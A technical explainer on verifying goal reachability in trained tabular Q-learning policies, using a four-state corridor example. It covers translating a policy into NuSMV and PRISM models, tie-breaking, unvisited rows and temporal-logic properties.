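# Verifying goal reachability in learned tabular reinforcement learning policies

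## Value tables, greedy policies and the question of reaching a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many steps it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In the simplest version, tabular reinforcement learning, the agent keeps a Q-table with one number for every pair of state and action. After training, it looks up the row for the current state and takes the action with the highest number.

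Designers often want something simpler than a high total reward, such as a robot arriving at its charging station or a game character getting out of a maze. This property, called goal reachability, holds if a run from the initial state eventually enters a goal state, either every time or with a stated probability. Given a finite table and a model of the environment, a computer can check this exactly using model checking, a technique that engineers developed for computer and software systems. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) describes it as a systematic, automatic check of whether a model of a system satisfies a desired property.

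### The environment and the corridor

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and, for every state and every action available there, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that when both sets are finite, one can draw the process as a graph with states as nodes and actions as edges. Some states are terminal, which means that the episode ends there.

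The example throughout is a corridor with four positions, which from left to right are s0, s1, s2 and the goal G. The agent can move left or right. Each move shifts it by one position, except that moving left in s0 hits the wall and leaves the agent in s0. Entering G gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of 0. The MDP is deterministic, meaning that each action in each state has only one possible successor state.

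An MDP also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward the longer the agent waits for it. In the corridor γ is 0.9, so a reward on the next step counts in full, the same reward one step later is multiplied by 0.9, and two steps later by 0.81. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the total reward finite when the agent could go on forever, and it favours short routes to the goal. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at any given step, which is 0.1 here.

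### How Q-learning fills the table

Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. The exact values satisfy a recursion, the Bellman optimality equation, in which the value of a pair equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected highest value in the next state. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can solve that by computation alone. Q-learning is a method for agents that lack this knowledge and have only their own experience. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, it changes one entry:

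Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × ( r + γ × max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) )

Here max Q(s′, ·) is the highest entry in the row of s′, or zero if s′ is terminal, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The expression in parentheses is the difference between the estimate from the latest step and the estimate already in the table. If α is 1, the new estimate replaces the old one, and if α is 0.5, the entry moves halfway towards the new estimate.

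Suppose the corridor table starts with zeros everywhere, α is 1, and the agent walks straight to the goal in each episode. In the first episode, the steps out of s0 and s1 change nothing because they give no reward and lead to rows of zeros. Only the last step changes the table, raising the entry for right in s2 to 1. In the second episode, the step from s1 to s2 uses that value to raise the entry for right in s1 to 0.9. In the third, the entry for right in s0 becomes 0.81. In *Q-Learning Lab*, which describes a browser tool for teaching the algorithm, Jueng (2026) calls this backward flow of value the most common point of confusion among students.

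Q-learning converges to the exact values if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often and the learning rate decays suitably. Real training runs are finite, and the policies they produce are sometimes poor. In *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, Raviv and Kugler (2023) ran plain Q-learning on Frozen Lake, a benchmark in which the agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it. On 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids, at various levels of randomness, the resulting policies had almost zero probability of reaching the goal.

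### The corridor's optimal table

The corridor is small enough that we can solve it by hand, working backwards from the goal. Moving right in s2 enters G, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so its value is 1. Moving right in s1 gives no reward and leads to s2, where the best entry is 1, so its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Moving right in s0 has value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The values for left follow from these. Left in s2 leads back to s1, where the best entry is 0.9, so it is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Left in s1 and left in s0 both lead to s0, where the best entry is 0.81, so each is worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The calculation assumed that right is the better move in every state, and right does have the higher value in every state of the finished table.

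| State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | 0.729 | 0.81 |
| s1 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| s2 | 0.81 | 1 |

Murphy works through a nearly identical example, a line of three ordinary states with an exit at each end, where only one exit gives a reward. The moves towards that exit have the same values, 0.81, 0.9 and 1.

These numbers are discounted returns, not probabilities. An agent that always moves right is certain to reach G from s0, but the entry is 0.81 because the reward is discounted over two steps. Verification needs the reachability value, which Chang and Bansal (2026) define in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* as the probability that a run from a given state, under a given policy, ever enters the target set. For the agent that always moves right, this probability is 1 from every state in the corridor, regardless of the distance to the goal.

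Reachability corresponds to an undiscounted reward of 1 at the goal. Chang and Bansal cite a 2022 result by Alur and colleagues that no general translation of reachability into discounted reward preserves the optimal policies. An agent with a perfect table for a discounted problem has therefore solved a problem related to reachability but different from it. In the corridor, the two problems have the same solution. In other environments, discounting can favour a policy that reaches the goal sooner but is less likely to reach it at all.

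### From values to behaviour

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state, and the greedy policy picks the action with the highest value in the Q-table. During training, the agent usually explores by taking a random action with some probability ε and the greedy action otherwise, so that it tries every action. After training, the agent stops exploring and follows only the greedy policy.

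*Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (Zhai, Baek and colleagues, 2021) calls a table of values for a deterministic MDP "successful" if its greedy policy leads from the initial state to a terminal state (in the paper's setting, the terminal states are the goals). Success depends only on which entry is highest in each row along the way. A corridor table with 0.3 for right and 0.2 for left in all three rows is wrong in every entry but still successful. Conversely, a small error in one entry can make a table unsuccessful. If the entry for left in s0 is raised from 0.729 to 0.82 in the optimal table, the other five entries remain exact, but an agent that starts in s0 walks into the wall forever.

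### What test episodes leave open

The usual way to judge a trained agent is to run it for a number of test episodes and average the return, the total reward per episode. If the test episodes for the altered table all start in s1 or s2, they all end in G and the average is a perfect 1. If the starts are spread evenly over s0, s1 and s2, the average drops to two thirds. The tester can then tell that something is wrong but not what, because in an environment with some randomness, an agent that fails one time in three from every state could have the same average. If the tester forgets to switch exploration off, the fault almost disappears from the results. With ε at 0.3, the agent moves right from s0 by accident with probability 0.15 at each step, so it leaves s0 within 20 steps in about 96 out of 100 episodes that start there.

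Jueng's measurements show where such faults can occur in practice. The tool's environment is a deterministic 5 × 5 grid with two walls, two pits and a goal, and the agent always starts in the same corner. Jueng trained ten agents for 50,000 episodes each and compared every greedy action with the exact solution. On average, the action was optimal in 98.5% of the non-terminal states, and no agent had more than one state with a suboptimal action. Since the grid has 20 non-terminal states, this means three of the ten agents had one such state each. These states were far from the start, and the agents had rarely visited them. An episode that starts in the usual corner and follows a good path never visits these states, so its return does not depend on the actions chosen there.

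Jueng measured whether actions were optimal, which is a stricter standard than reaching the goal. A suboptimal action may lead the agent on a short detour or into a wall repeatedly, and the 98.5% figure does not distinguish between these cases.

Testing can also miss rare failures by chance. A policy that misses the goal in 0.3% of episodes will get through 1,000 test episodes without a failure about one time in twenty. When an episode hits its time limit, the tester cannot tell whether the agent was slow or stuck.

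A test is as good as a proof in one case, when the environment is deterministic and there is only one possible start. The test runs the greedy policy for as many steps as there are states. By then the agent has either reached the goal or returned to a state it had already visited, where it will repeat its earlier action and so loop forever. A proof over all states gives the same kind of certainty for every start, every random outcome and runs of any length.

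Such a proof is about a transition system, which consists of a set of states, a set of initial states and a relation saying which state can follow which. *Model Checking* (Cunha, 2017), a set of university lecture slides, also requires every state to have at least one successor, so that runs never stop, and adds labels that record which facts are true in each state. Under the greedy policy for the optimal table, the corridor becomes the chain s0 → s1 → s2 → G, with a loop at G so that the run can continue.

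A model checker is a program that takes a system like this and a property written in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about what happens over time) and decides whether the property holds. Raviv and Kugler use a model checker to determine whether the learned model reaches the goal from all of its possible initial states.

When the environment is random, fixing the policy turns the MDP into an induced Markov chain, which has no choices left in it. A probabilistic model checker can then compute the probability of reaching the goal. *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes this procedure using the model checker Storm, and describes reachability as among the most fundamental properties to verify.

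### Why a table is easier to verify than a network

A Q-table needs a row for every state, and each added feature multiplies the number of states. Ten features with ten possible values each make ten billion rows. For problems of that size, researchers replace the table with a neural network, which computes the Q-values from a description of the state.

Replacing the table with a neural network makes verification much harder. Comparing the numbers in one row of a table shows exactly what the agent does in that state, and reading the whole table once gives a complete list of its decisions. No such list exists for a network that accepts continuous inputs, such as sensor readings, so a verifier has to reason about infinitely many inputs at once. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) note in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* that doing this exactly is NP-hard,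 and that the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. Many tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is sure to contain every output the network can produce but may contain others. If the set is too loose, the check is inconclusive. A tabular policy doesn't need to be approximated, so verifying it avoids these difficulties.

The contrast between tables and networks is less sharp when the number of states is finite, because one can query a network in each state and record its decisions in a table. The method in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) therefore works with any learning algorithm, provided that the algorithm and the environment together respect the Markov property. It combines an MDP, a trained policy and a temporal-logic formula into a single model and passes it to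 Storm. The main distinction is thus between problems whose states a computer can enumerate and problems whose states it cannot, and tables exist only for the first, easier kind.

Most current research is about the hard case, in which the policy is a deep neural network. Marzari and colleagues assume this throughout their survey. They sort methods by temporal scope, and the most mature class, "step-wise" verification, checks single decisions without regard to what follows. In their example, a robot with an obstacle straight ahead must never choose to go forward, whatever the bounded noise in its sensors. Only three entries in their main table of methods cover more than one step. They report that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks and that its dominant bottleneck is scalability, since reasoning about whole trajectories rapidly expands the number of states to consider.

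Step-wise checks are of little use for goal reachability. When the agent with the altered table bumps into the wall in s0, no single bump does any harm, but the agent fails because it keeps repeating the move. A check on individual decisions would miss this failure unless someone had already worked out which moves lead to the goal. Marzari and colleagues make a similar observation about safety, where a policy can be robust at every step and still fail over a long run because small errors compound.

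With a table, at least, the multi-step question starts from a manageable set of nodes, one per state, with one known action in each. Verification also needs the transitions between those nodes, which have to come from somewhere other than the table. For example, none of the six numbers in the corridor table records that moving right in s0 leads to s1. Q-learning doesn't need to represent transitions explicitly, and this is much of its appeal. Chang and Bansal point out that such a learner stores on the order of |S| × |A| numbers, for |S| states and |A| actions, whereas one that estimates the transitions stores on the order of |S|² × |A|.

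## Turning a learned table into a transition system

Verification needs a single model that combines the agent's choices with the environment's transitions. In *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, Raviv and Kugler write this model as a triple, T = ⟨V, θ, ρ⟩. Here V is a set of variables that encode the state, θ is a condition that every starting state must satisfy, and ρ is the transition relation, which links each state to the one that follows when the agent takes its greedy action.

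In the corridor, V contains one variable for the agent's position, θ permits s0, s1 and s2, and ρ consists of the pairs (s0, s1), (s1, s2), (s2, G) and (G, G). The triple does not include the rewards, the discount factor or the learning rate. It also omits the Q-values, since ρ depends only on which entry in each row is the highest.

### The corridor as a model file

SMV is the input language of the model checker NuSMV. The corridor with its optimal table looks like this in SMV:

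```
MODULE main
VAR
  pos : {s0, s1, s2, goal};
DEFINE
  go_right := case
      pos = s0 : TRUE;      -- 0.81 against 0.729
      pos = s1 : TRUE;      -- 0.9 against 0.729
      pos = s2 : TRUE;      -- 1 against 0.81
      TRUE     : FALSE;     -- goal: no move left to make
    esac;
ASSIGN
  init(pos) := {s0, s1, s2};
  next(pos) := case
      pos = s0 & go_right : s1;
      pos = s1 & go_right : s2;
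      pos = s2 & go_right : goal;
      pos = s1            : s0;
      pos = s2            : s1;
      TRUE                : pos;
    esac;
```

The VAR line declares V, the init line gives θ, and the two case blocks together give ρ. In each block, NuSMV uses the first line whose condition holds. The first block contains the policy, taken from the table. The second contains the rules of the corridor, and its last line covers both hitting the wall in s0 and staying at the goal. (The goal needs a longer name here because SMV reserves the letter G for a temporal operator.) Splitting the file this way doesn't add states because, as Cavada, Cimatti and colleagues explain in *NuSMV 2.7 Tutorial*, a DEFINE introduces no new variable.

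With the altered table from the previous section, which has 0.82 for left in s0, only one word in this file changes. The first TRUE in the policy block becomes FALSE, so s0 leads back to itself.

The result depends on the init line as well as the policy. NuSMV checks whether a property holds in all the initial states, according to NuSMV's *Tutorial* for an older version. With the altered table, the check therefore fails if θ includes s0 and succeeds if θ contains only s1 and s2. Omitting the init line makes every value of pos, including the goal, a possible initial state.

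SMV also accepts θ and ρ as logical formulas, under the keywords INIT and TRANS. This is more flexible, but a contradiction in the formulas can leave a state with no successor or the model with no initial state. Cavada and colleagues warn that some properties then become vacuously true. For example, "every run reaches the goal" holds in a model with no runs. The assignment style above avoids this, so it is better for script-generated files that nobody reads.

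For anything larger than the corridor, a script has to write the file. In a 2022 conference talk, *Formal Verification through Python*, Raviv, Reginiano and Bronshtein described a Python program that generates the text file, runs NuSMV as a subprocess and parses the answer. They used it on an agent that learned Frozen Lake by Q-learning. Such a script goes through the table once, finding the highest entry in each row and writing a line for the policy block, then goes through the states to write the lines for the environment. If readability doesn't matter, it can combine the policy and environment into one line per state, such as "pos = s0 : s1", or 400 lines for a 20 × 20 grid.

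The most likely bug in such a script is mismatched numbering. If the table counts cells row by row and the environment block counts them column by column, the file is valid SMV but doesn't describe the trained agent. An easy check is to run the real agent from a few starts and compare its path with a simulated path through the model. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the model checker Storm, also recommends simulating and visualising a model before checking any property.

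### Where the transitions come from

The second block of the corridor file came from the description of the corridor, which we knew completely. An engineer can often do the same for a board game, a puzzle or a program with written rules. The verdict is then a theorem about the rules as the engineer wrote them. How much we can conclude about the agent depends on how well those rules match the environment in which it will act.

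There are now two descriptions of the environment, one for training and one for verification, and they may disagree. COOL-MC, a tool that connects reinforcement learning to Storm, accepts a simulator for training and a separate formal model for verification. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) state in *COOL-MC* that the tool assumes no formal relation between the two, so the user has to make sure that they agree. To avoid this problem, the user can supply only the formal model, which COOL-MC wraps as a training environment so that the agent learns in the same model that Storm later checks.

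When the only description of the environment is a simulator, a program can extract the transitions by enumeration. Volk and colleagues do this for First Orchard, a children's game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The user gives their Python library two functions. One returns the actions available in a state, and the other returns every possible next state, with its probability, for a given state and action. Starting from the initial state, the library calls these functions on each new state it finds until no new states turn up. A small version of the game has 90 states and the full version has about 22,500.

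Enumeration removes the transcription step, since the verdict applies to the simulator's own code, but it has two preconditions. First, the number of states must be finite. An unbounded variable, such as a counter of total steps, violates this, so the library stops at a configurable maximum size. Second, the program must recognise when two states are the same, using an equality test that accounts for everything that affects what happens next. If a robot's battery level affects its movement but the test ignores it, the program merges states with full and empty batteries, and the model is wrong.

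V must likewise include every variable the environment depends on, even if the table ignores it. In one experiment by Gross and colleagues, a taxi agent perceives all fuel levels from 6 to 10 as 6. The model still has to track the real fuel level because the taxi stops when its tank is empty. The script looks up the action in the row for the perceived level and computes the next state from the real one.

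Many simulators return only one sampled outcome per call instead of the full distribution. If the environment is deterministic and the program can put the simulator into any chosen state, one call per state with the greedy action yields all of ρ. In a random environment, the engineer has to estimate probabilities from the frequencies of the sampled outcomes. The same is true when the data come from the real world and no simulator exists.

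*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) verifies a policy in a model of this kind, a public benchmark built from about 17,000 records of intensive-care patients. The model has 716 clinical states, each a cluster of similar patient conditions, and 25 actions, which are combinations of fluid and drug doses. The goal is survival, and Storm computed that the trained policy reaches it with probability 0.8751, the highest value that any policy can achieve in the model. This figure is correct to four decimals for the model but much less informative about real patients, because the clusters discard clinical detail and the transition probabilities reflect how hospitals treated sepsis between 2001 and 2012. Gross repeats the benchmark designers' warning against using the benchmark to guide medical practice.

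Estimating a model from data can make reachability results wrong, because an outcome that never occurs in the data gets an estimated probability of zero and ρ lacks that transition. Suppose that moving right in s1 drops the agent through a trapdoor 1% of the time. A log with 100 such moves has a 37% chance of containing no fall. The model built from such a log has no trapdoor, and the checker reports that the agent reaches the goal with probability 1.

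Small errors in the probabilities can matter too. Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of 1/6 for each face of the die in First Orchard with an interval from 5/36 to 7/36. Such a model is called an interval MDP, and Storm can resolve the uncertainty either in the player's favour or against it. The best achievable probability of winning is 0.63 with a fair die, while with the intervals it is 0.80 in the favourable case and 0.43 in the unfavourable one. For a learned table, the unfavourable value is the useful one because it is a guarantee for every set of probabilities within the intervals. If the intervals all contain the true values with 95% joint confidence, the guarantee also holds with 95% confidence. The intervals only help with transitions that are in the model, so the engineer must still add possible outcomes that never appeared in the data.

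### Random environments and random policies

SMV describes which states can follow which, but not how likely each one is. Raviv and Kugler therefore turn to the probabilistic model checker PRISM when they need a probability. The model is then the induced Markov chain from the previous section. If π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and P(s′|s, a) is the probability that this action leads to s′, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

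P(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s) × P(s′|s, a)

where the sum runs over all actions. In an example by Gross and Spieker, the agent goes up with probability 0.3, and going up leads to a particular next state with probability 0.2. That action then contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of the transition, and the other actions contribute their own products.

For the greedy policy, π(a|s) is 1 for the best action and 0 for the rest, so the sum has only one term. Under the ε-greedy policy, the best action has probability 1 − ε + ε/|A| and every other action has probability ε/|A|. A softmax policy makes the probabilities depend on the size of the values:

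π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b, and the temperature τ controls how random the policy is. When τ is close to zero, the policy is nearly greedy, and when τ is large, all actions are about equally likely. For the corridor's optimal table, the probabilities of moving right are as follows.

| State | Greedy | ε-greedy, ε = 0.3 | Softmax, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
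| s0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| s1 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| s2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

With this table, all three policies reach the goal with probability 1. With the altered table, the probability of moving right in s0 falls to 0 under the greedy policy, 0.15 under ε-greedy and 0.48 under softmax. The greedy agent never leaves s0, but the other two still reach the goal with probability 1 because they eventually make enough moves to the right. In environments with hazards, randomness can instead cause failure. In one game that Gross and Spieker verified, the probability of a collision was 0 when the agent always took its most likely action and 1 when it sampled its actions. The model must therefore contain the policy the agent will use in deployment, including any exploration that stays switched on.

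The formula handles randomness in the environment and in the policy together. Suppose the corridor's floor is slippery, so that each move goes in the opposite direction with probability 0.1. An ε-greedy agent in s1 then reaches s2 in two ways, by choosing right and not slipping or by choosing left and slipping. The total is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.78. For the greedy policy, the slippery corridor is this file in the PRISM language, which Storm also reads:

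```
dtmc
module corridor
  pos : [0..3] init 0;
  [] pos=0 -> 0.9:(pos'=1) + 0.1:(pos'=0);
  [] pos=1 -> 0.9:(pos'=2) + 0.1:(pos'=0);
  [] pos=2 -> 0.9:(pos'=3) + 0.1:(pos'=1);
  [] pos=3 -> 1.0:(pos'=3);
endmodule
label "goal" = pos=3;
```

The first line stands for "discrete-time Markov chain", and each command lists the possible next positions with their probabilities. An appendix to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contains the same kind of file for an MDP combined with its optimal policy. That file has two variables, and each command covers one combination of their values.

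### Building only the reachable part

A script that writes one line per state has to go through the whole state space, even though the agent may only ever visit a small part of it. The alternative is to build the model outwards from the start. Gross gives the procedure that COOL-MC uses:

1. Take the initial state and add it to the model.
2. Ask the policy for its action in that state.
3. Add a transition to every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
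4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of these states, skipping any that the model already contains and any that cannot affect the property.

For goal reachability, the last condition means that the construction can stop at the goal, since nothing that happens afterwards changes the result.

This saves memory because it leaves out the states the agent never reaches and the actions it never takes. How much each contributes depends on the environment. For a taxi that transports passengers on limited fuel, Gross and colleagues report that the full MDP has 8,576 states and 39,608 transitions, while a trained policy induces a chain with 252 states and 507 transitions. In the sepsis model, the policy can lead to every state, but the number of transitions still drops from 112,821 to 35,045.

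The savings can be large enough to make an otherwise infeasible check possible. In one *COOL-MC* benchmark, an agent avoids two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid. The full MDP has over a million states and about 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory trying to check it on a laptop with 8 GB. The induced chain still has a million states but only 29 million transitions, and Storm could check it. Building the chain took 52 minutes and checking it took under 4. On a 12 × 12 grid, the induced chain has 89 million transitions, and the check failed even with the policy applied.

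This benefit is smaller when the agent explores. Gross and Spieker expand every action with nonzero probability, which under an ε-greedy or softmax policy means every available action. The construction then leaves out only the states that no sequence of actions can reach from the start.

The smaller model also supports a narrower conclusion, because it covers only the starts it was built from. If the construction begins in s2, the corridor model contains only s2 and G, so it misses any fault in s0. The faulty states that Jueng found far from the start of a 5 × 5 grid would also be missing if no run from the usual corner led to them.

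PRISM models often have one initial state, so a designer who wants several starts can add an artificial state that leads to each of them. Gross does this for the sepsis model, using the frequencies with which patients arrive in each condition, so the result is an average over patients. For the altered corridor table, an artificial start that leads to s0, s1 and s2 with equal probability gives 2/3, the same ambiguous figure that test episodes gave. A designer who wants a guarantee for every start should compute the probability from each one separately.

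### Ties and unvisited rows

So far, we have assumed that each row has a single highest entry. But if the table starts at zero and the learning rate is 1, then after one training episode in the corridor, the entry for right in s2 is 1 and the other five are still 0, so left and right are tied in s0 and s1.

A common implementation scans the row from one end and keeps the first entry with the highest value. If left comes first, the agent stays in s0 forever, and if right comes first, it goes straight to the goal. If the agent breaks ties at random, it reaches the goal with probability 1. Because the outcome from s0 depends on how the code breaks ties, the script should call the agent's own selection function rather than reimplement it.

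If the tie-breaking rule is unknown or might change, the model can allow every tied action. In SMV, the right-hand side of an assignment can be a set, so the line for s0 becomes "pos = s0 : {s0, s1}" and the checker explores both successors. The probabilistic counterpart is a permissive policy, which allows several actions in a state. Applying it yields an MDP instead of a Markov chain, and Gross and colleagues use such models to compute best-case and worst-case probabilities. For the corridor after one episode, the probability of reaching the goal from s0 is 1 in the best case and 0 in the worst. If the worst-case probability is high enough, the policy is acceptable under any tie-breaking rule.

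Rows that the agent never visited are an extreme case of the same problem. If all entries start at zero, the whole row is tied and the greedy action depends on the order of the columns, not on learning. Partly visited rows can be worse, because an action the agent never tried can look better than those it did. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and the table starts at zero. Every action the agent has tried then has a negative value, so an untried action, still at zero, looks best. The same happens with positive rewards if the designer starts the table at high values to encourage exploration. This is useful during training because it makes the agent try the action and correct the entry. In a frozen table the entry is never corrected, so the agent may choose the same action each time it returns to that state.

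The values alone don't show which rows are affected. After the first corridor episode, the agent has moved right in s1 once, but that entry is still 0, the same as the entry for left, which it never tried. To tell them apart, the training program needs to count visits. The designer can then model unvisited rows according to the question. If the question is what the deployed agent will do, the model should contain the action the code would pick. If the question is whether the agent succeeds because of what it learned, the model can leave the choice open in those rows or treat reaching one as a failure.

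### Illegal actions, endings and time limits

A learned table contains an entry for every action in every state, even where the action is impossible. An environment may ignore an impossible action, forbid it or end the episode, and the model must do the same. Suppose the verifier removes left from s0 in the model as an illegal action. The altered table then passes the check because right is the only action remaining in s0. If the deployed agent doesn't filter its actions in the same way, it still chooses left and walks into the wall.

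Such conventions can differ even between versions of one environment. De Sanctis (2025), in *Case Study Report*, a student project on Frozen Lake, generated model files for the checker SPIN from the map of the lake. The files treat a move off the grid as a violation in the version without slipping but allow it in the slippery version, since an agent near the edge can slip towards it without choosing to.

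The table usually has rows for terminal states, which keep their initial values because the agent never acts in those states. If a script treats these rows like any others, the agent in the model can continue after the episode has ended. On Frozen Lake, falling into a hole ends the episode, but in such a model the agent can leave the hole and possibly reach the goal. The script should instead give each terminal state a single transition back to itself, as in the last command of the PRISM file above. Many simulators also restart automatically when an episode ends. If the enumeration includes these restarts as transitions, an agent that reaches the goal in one episode out of ten will eventually reach it with probability 1 in the model.

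A correct verdict that the agent reaches the goal can be misleading if the task has a time limit. In the corridor, the ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.3 is certain to reach the goal eventually, but its probability of doing so from s0 within three steps is only 0.85³ ≈ 0.61. If the real task has a limit, the model needs one too. The designer can add a step counter to V, which turns 4 positions into 84 states for a limit of 20 steps. Storm can also compute the probability of reaching a target within a given number of steps without a counter in the model file. Volk and colleagues use such queries to plot the probability of winning First Orchard within each number of rounds up to 40.

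### Tables that keep learning

The translation assumes that the agent's behaviour depends only on its current state. This assumption fails for an agent that keeps updating its table in deployment, because its next action also depends on its earlier experience. An exact model of such an agent would have to include the table in V, and the number of possible tables is enormous.

A single update can change the result. Suppose that in the corridor a move right occasionally fails and leaves the agent in place, while a move left never fails. The agent starts with the optimal table, its learning rate is 1, and ties go to left. If a move right from s0 fails, the update lowers the entry for right to 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, which equals the entry for left. The agent now chooses left, so the verdict for the original table no longer applies. A check of the new table would report that the agent is stuck in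 s0 forever, but this is also wrong if the agent is still learning. After it hits the wall once, the update lowers the entry for left to 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656, and the agent tries to move right again.

A verdict therefore applies to a frozen copy of the table. Gross and colleagues designed COOL-MC so that users can check a policy at any stage of training, and the same procedure works for periodic checks in deployment. For a greedy agent in an unchanged environment, many of these checks are unnecessary. If the greedy action hasn't changed in any state of the model, the transition system is the same and the old verdict still holds. This shortcut rarely works with a softmax policy, since almost any change to a value also changes the transition probabilities.

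## Stating the goal property and deciding it

Model checking requires a precise property as well as a precise model, and "the agent reaches the goal" can mean several things. In *Prediction and Control of Stochastic Agents Using Formal Methods*, Raviv and Kugler first ask, "Does the current model reach the goal from all optional initial states?", then rephrase this for temporal logic as "Is Finally the goal state always reachable?" The most natural reading of the first version is that every run from every initial state must reach the goal. The second could also mean that the agent never enters a state from which it cannot reach the goal, which is a weaker requirement. An agent can pass one of these checks and fail another, so the designer has to choose which to use.

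### Six properties and their formulas

Temporal logics describe runs with a few operators. F means "eventually", G means "always" and X means "in the next state". Since G now denotes an operator, "goal" denotes the goal state in the formulas below.

In linear temporal logic (LTL), a formula describes a single run, and a system satisfies it if every run from every initial state does. Computation tree logic (CTL) puts a quantifier before each temporal operator, either A for "on all runs from here" or E for "on some run from here". Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces the quantifier with a bound on the probability that a run from here satisfies the formula.

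| Meaning | Formula | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Some run reaches the goal | EF goal | CTL |
| Every run reaches the goal | AF goal | CTL (F goal in LTL) |
| The goal stays reachable from every state the agent can get into | AG EF goal | CTL |
| The agent reaches the goal with probability 1 | P≥1 [F goal] | PCTL |
| The agent reaches the goal with probability at least p | P≥p [F goal] | PCTL |
| The agent reaches the goal within k steps with probability at least p | P≥p [F≤k goal] | PCTL |

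Katoen (2011), in the university lecture *PCTL Expressiveness*, proves that EF goal is equivalent to the probabilistic formula P>0 [F goal]. A run that reaches the goal does so after finitely many steps, and the product of finitely many positive probabilities is positive.

PCTL formulas can be nested. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2023) give the example of a communication protocol in which, whenever the sender tries to send a message, it arrives within three steps with probability at least 0.99. A similar formula for an agent is P≥1 [G P≥0.99 [F≤20 goal]]. It is true if, from every state it can get into, the agent has at least a 99% chance of reaching the goal within 20 steps.

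Raviv and Kugler's first question corresponds most closely to AF goal. In their second, "Finally" suggests F goal, while "always reachable" suggests AG EF goal, which LTL cannot express. To get a probability instead of true or false, they use the PCTL query P=? [F state=Goal].

### When every state has one successor

In a deterministic environment, the greedy policy gives each state exactly one successor, so there is only one run from each start state. Reaching the goal on some run is then the same as reaching it on every run, and the probability of reaching it is either 0 or 1. If the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, EF, AF, AG EF and P≥1 are equivalent. Only the step limit adds a further requirement, because it depends on how many steps the run takes to reach the goal.

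The run reaches the goal, stops in a dead end such as a hole, or repeats a cycle forever. The following algorithm determines which of these happens from each state.

1. Mark the goal as "succeeds" and every other terminal state as "fails".
2. Pick an unmarked state and follow the successors from there, keeping a list of the states along the way. Stop on arriving at a marked state or at a state already on the list.
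3. If the last state has a mark, give the same mark to every state on the list. If it was already on the list, the agent is in a cycle without the goal, so mark the whole list as "fails".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every state has a mark.

Each state joins a list only once, so the running time is proportional to the number of states. Finding the greedy actions beforehand requires one pass through the table, which usually takes longer because it covers every action in every state.

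Suppose that training leaves the corridor table with 0.80 for left and 0.78 for right in s0, while the other two rows are optimal. As with the altered table earlier, the greedy agent never leaves s0. Starting from s0, the algorithm puts s0 on the list, finds that its successor is also s0, and marks it as "fails". Starting from s1, it follows s1 → s2 → goal and marks both states as "succeeds". AF goal is therefore false if s0 is a possible start, and the counterexample is the run

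s0 → s0 → s0 → …

A counterexample is a run that shows how the agent violates the property. This one is infinite, but a model checker can report it in finite form as a loop. In general, the report has a stem, which leads from the start to the loop, followed by the loop. If the faulty row were in s2 instead of s0, the agent would turn back just before the goal. The run from s0 would then have s0 as its stem and alternate between s1 and s2 forever. That fault would make the agent fail from all three starts, whereas the fault in s0 affects only runs that start there.

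### Computing a probability

Suppose the table is optimal again but the floor at s1 is damaged. Moving right from s1 now succeeds with probability 0.7, leaves the agent in place with probability 0.2, and drops it into a hole with probability 0.1, which ends the episode. All other moves work as before.

Let x be the probability of reaching the goal from s1. If the agent advances to s2, it is certain to succeed. If it stays, it is in the same position as before, so its chance is x again. If it falls, its chance is 0. This gives

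x = 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × x + 0.1 × 0

or x = 0.2x + 0.7. Subtracting 0.2x from both sides gives 0.8x = 0.7, so x = 0.875. The agent always gets from s0 to s1, so the probability from s0 is also 0.875.

The same method works for any finite Markov chain, with one equation per state. Katoen (2006), in *Qualitative Properties in Markov Chains*, divides the states into those that cannot reach the goal, those known to reach it with probability 1, and the rest. For the rest, the probabilities form a vector x that satisfies

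x = Ax + b

Here A contains the probabilities of moving between the undecided states, and b contains the probability of moving from each of them directly into a state with value 1. In the damaged corridor, the undecided states are s0 and s1. The hole has value 0, and s2 and the goal have value 1.

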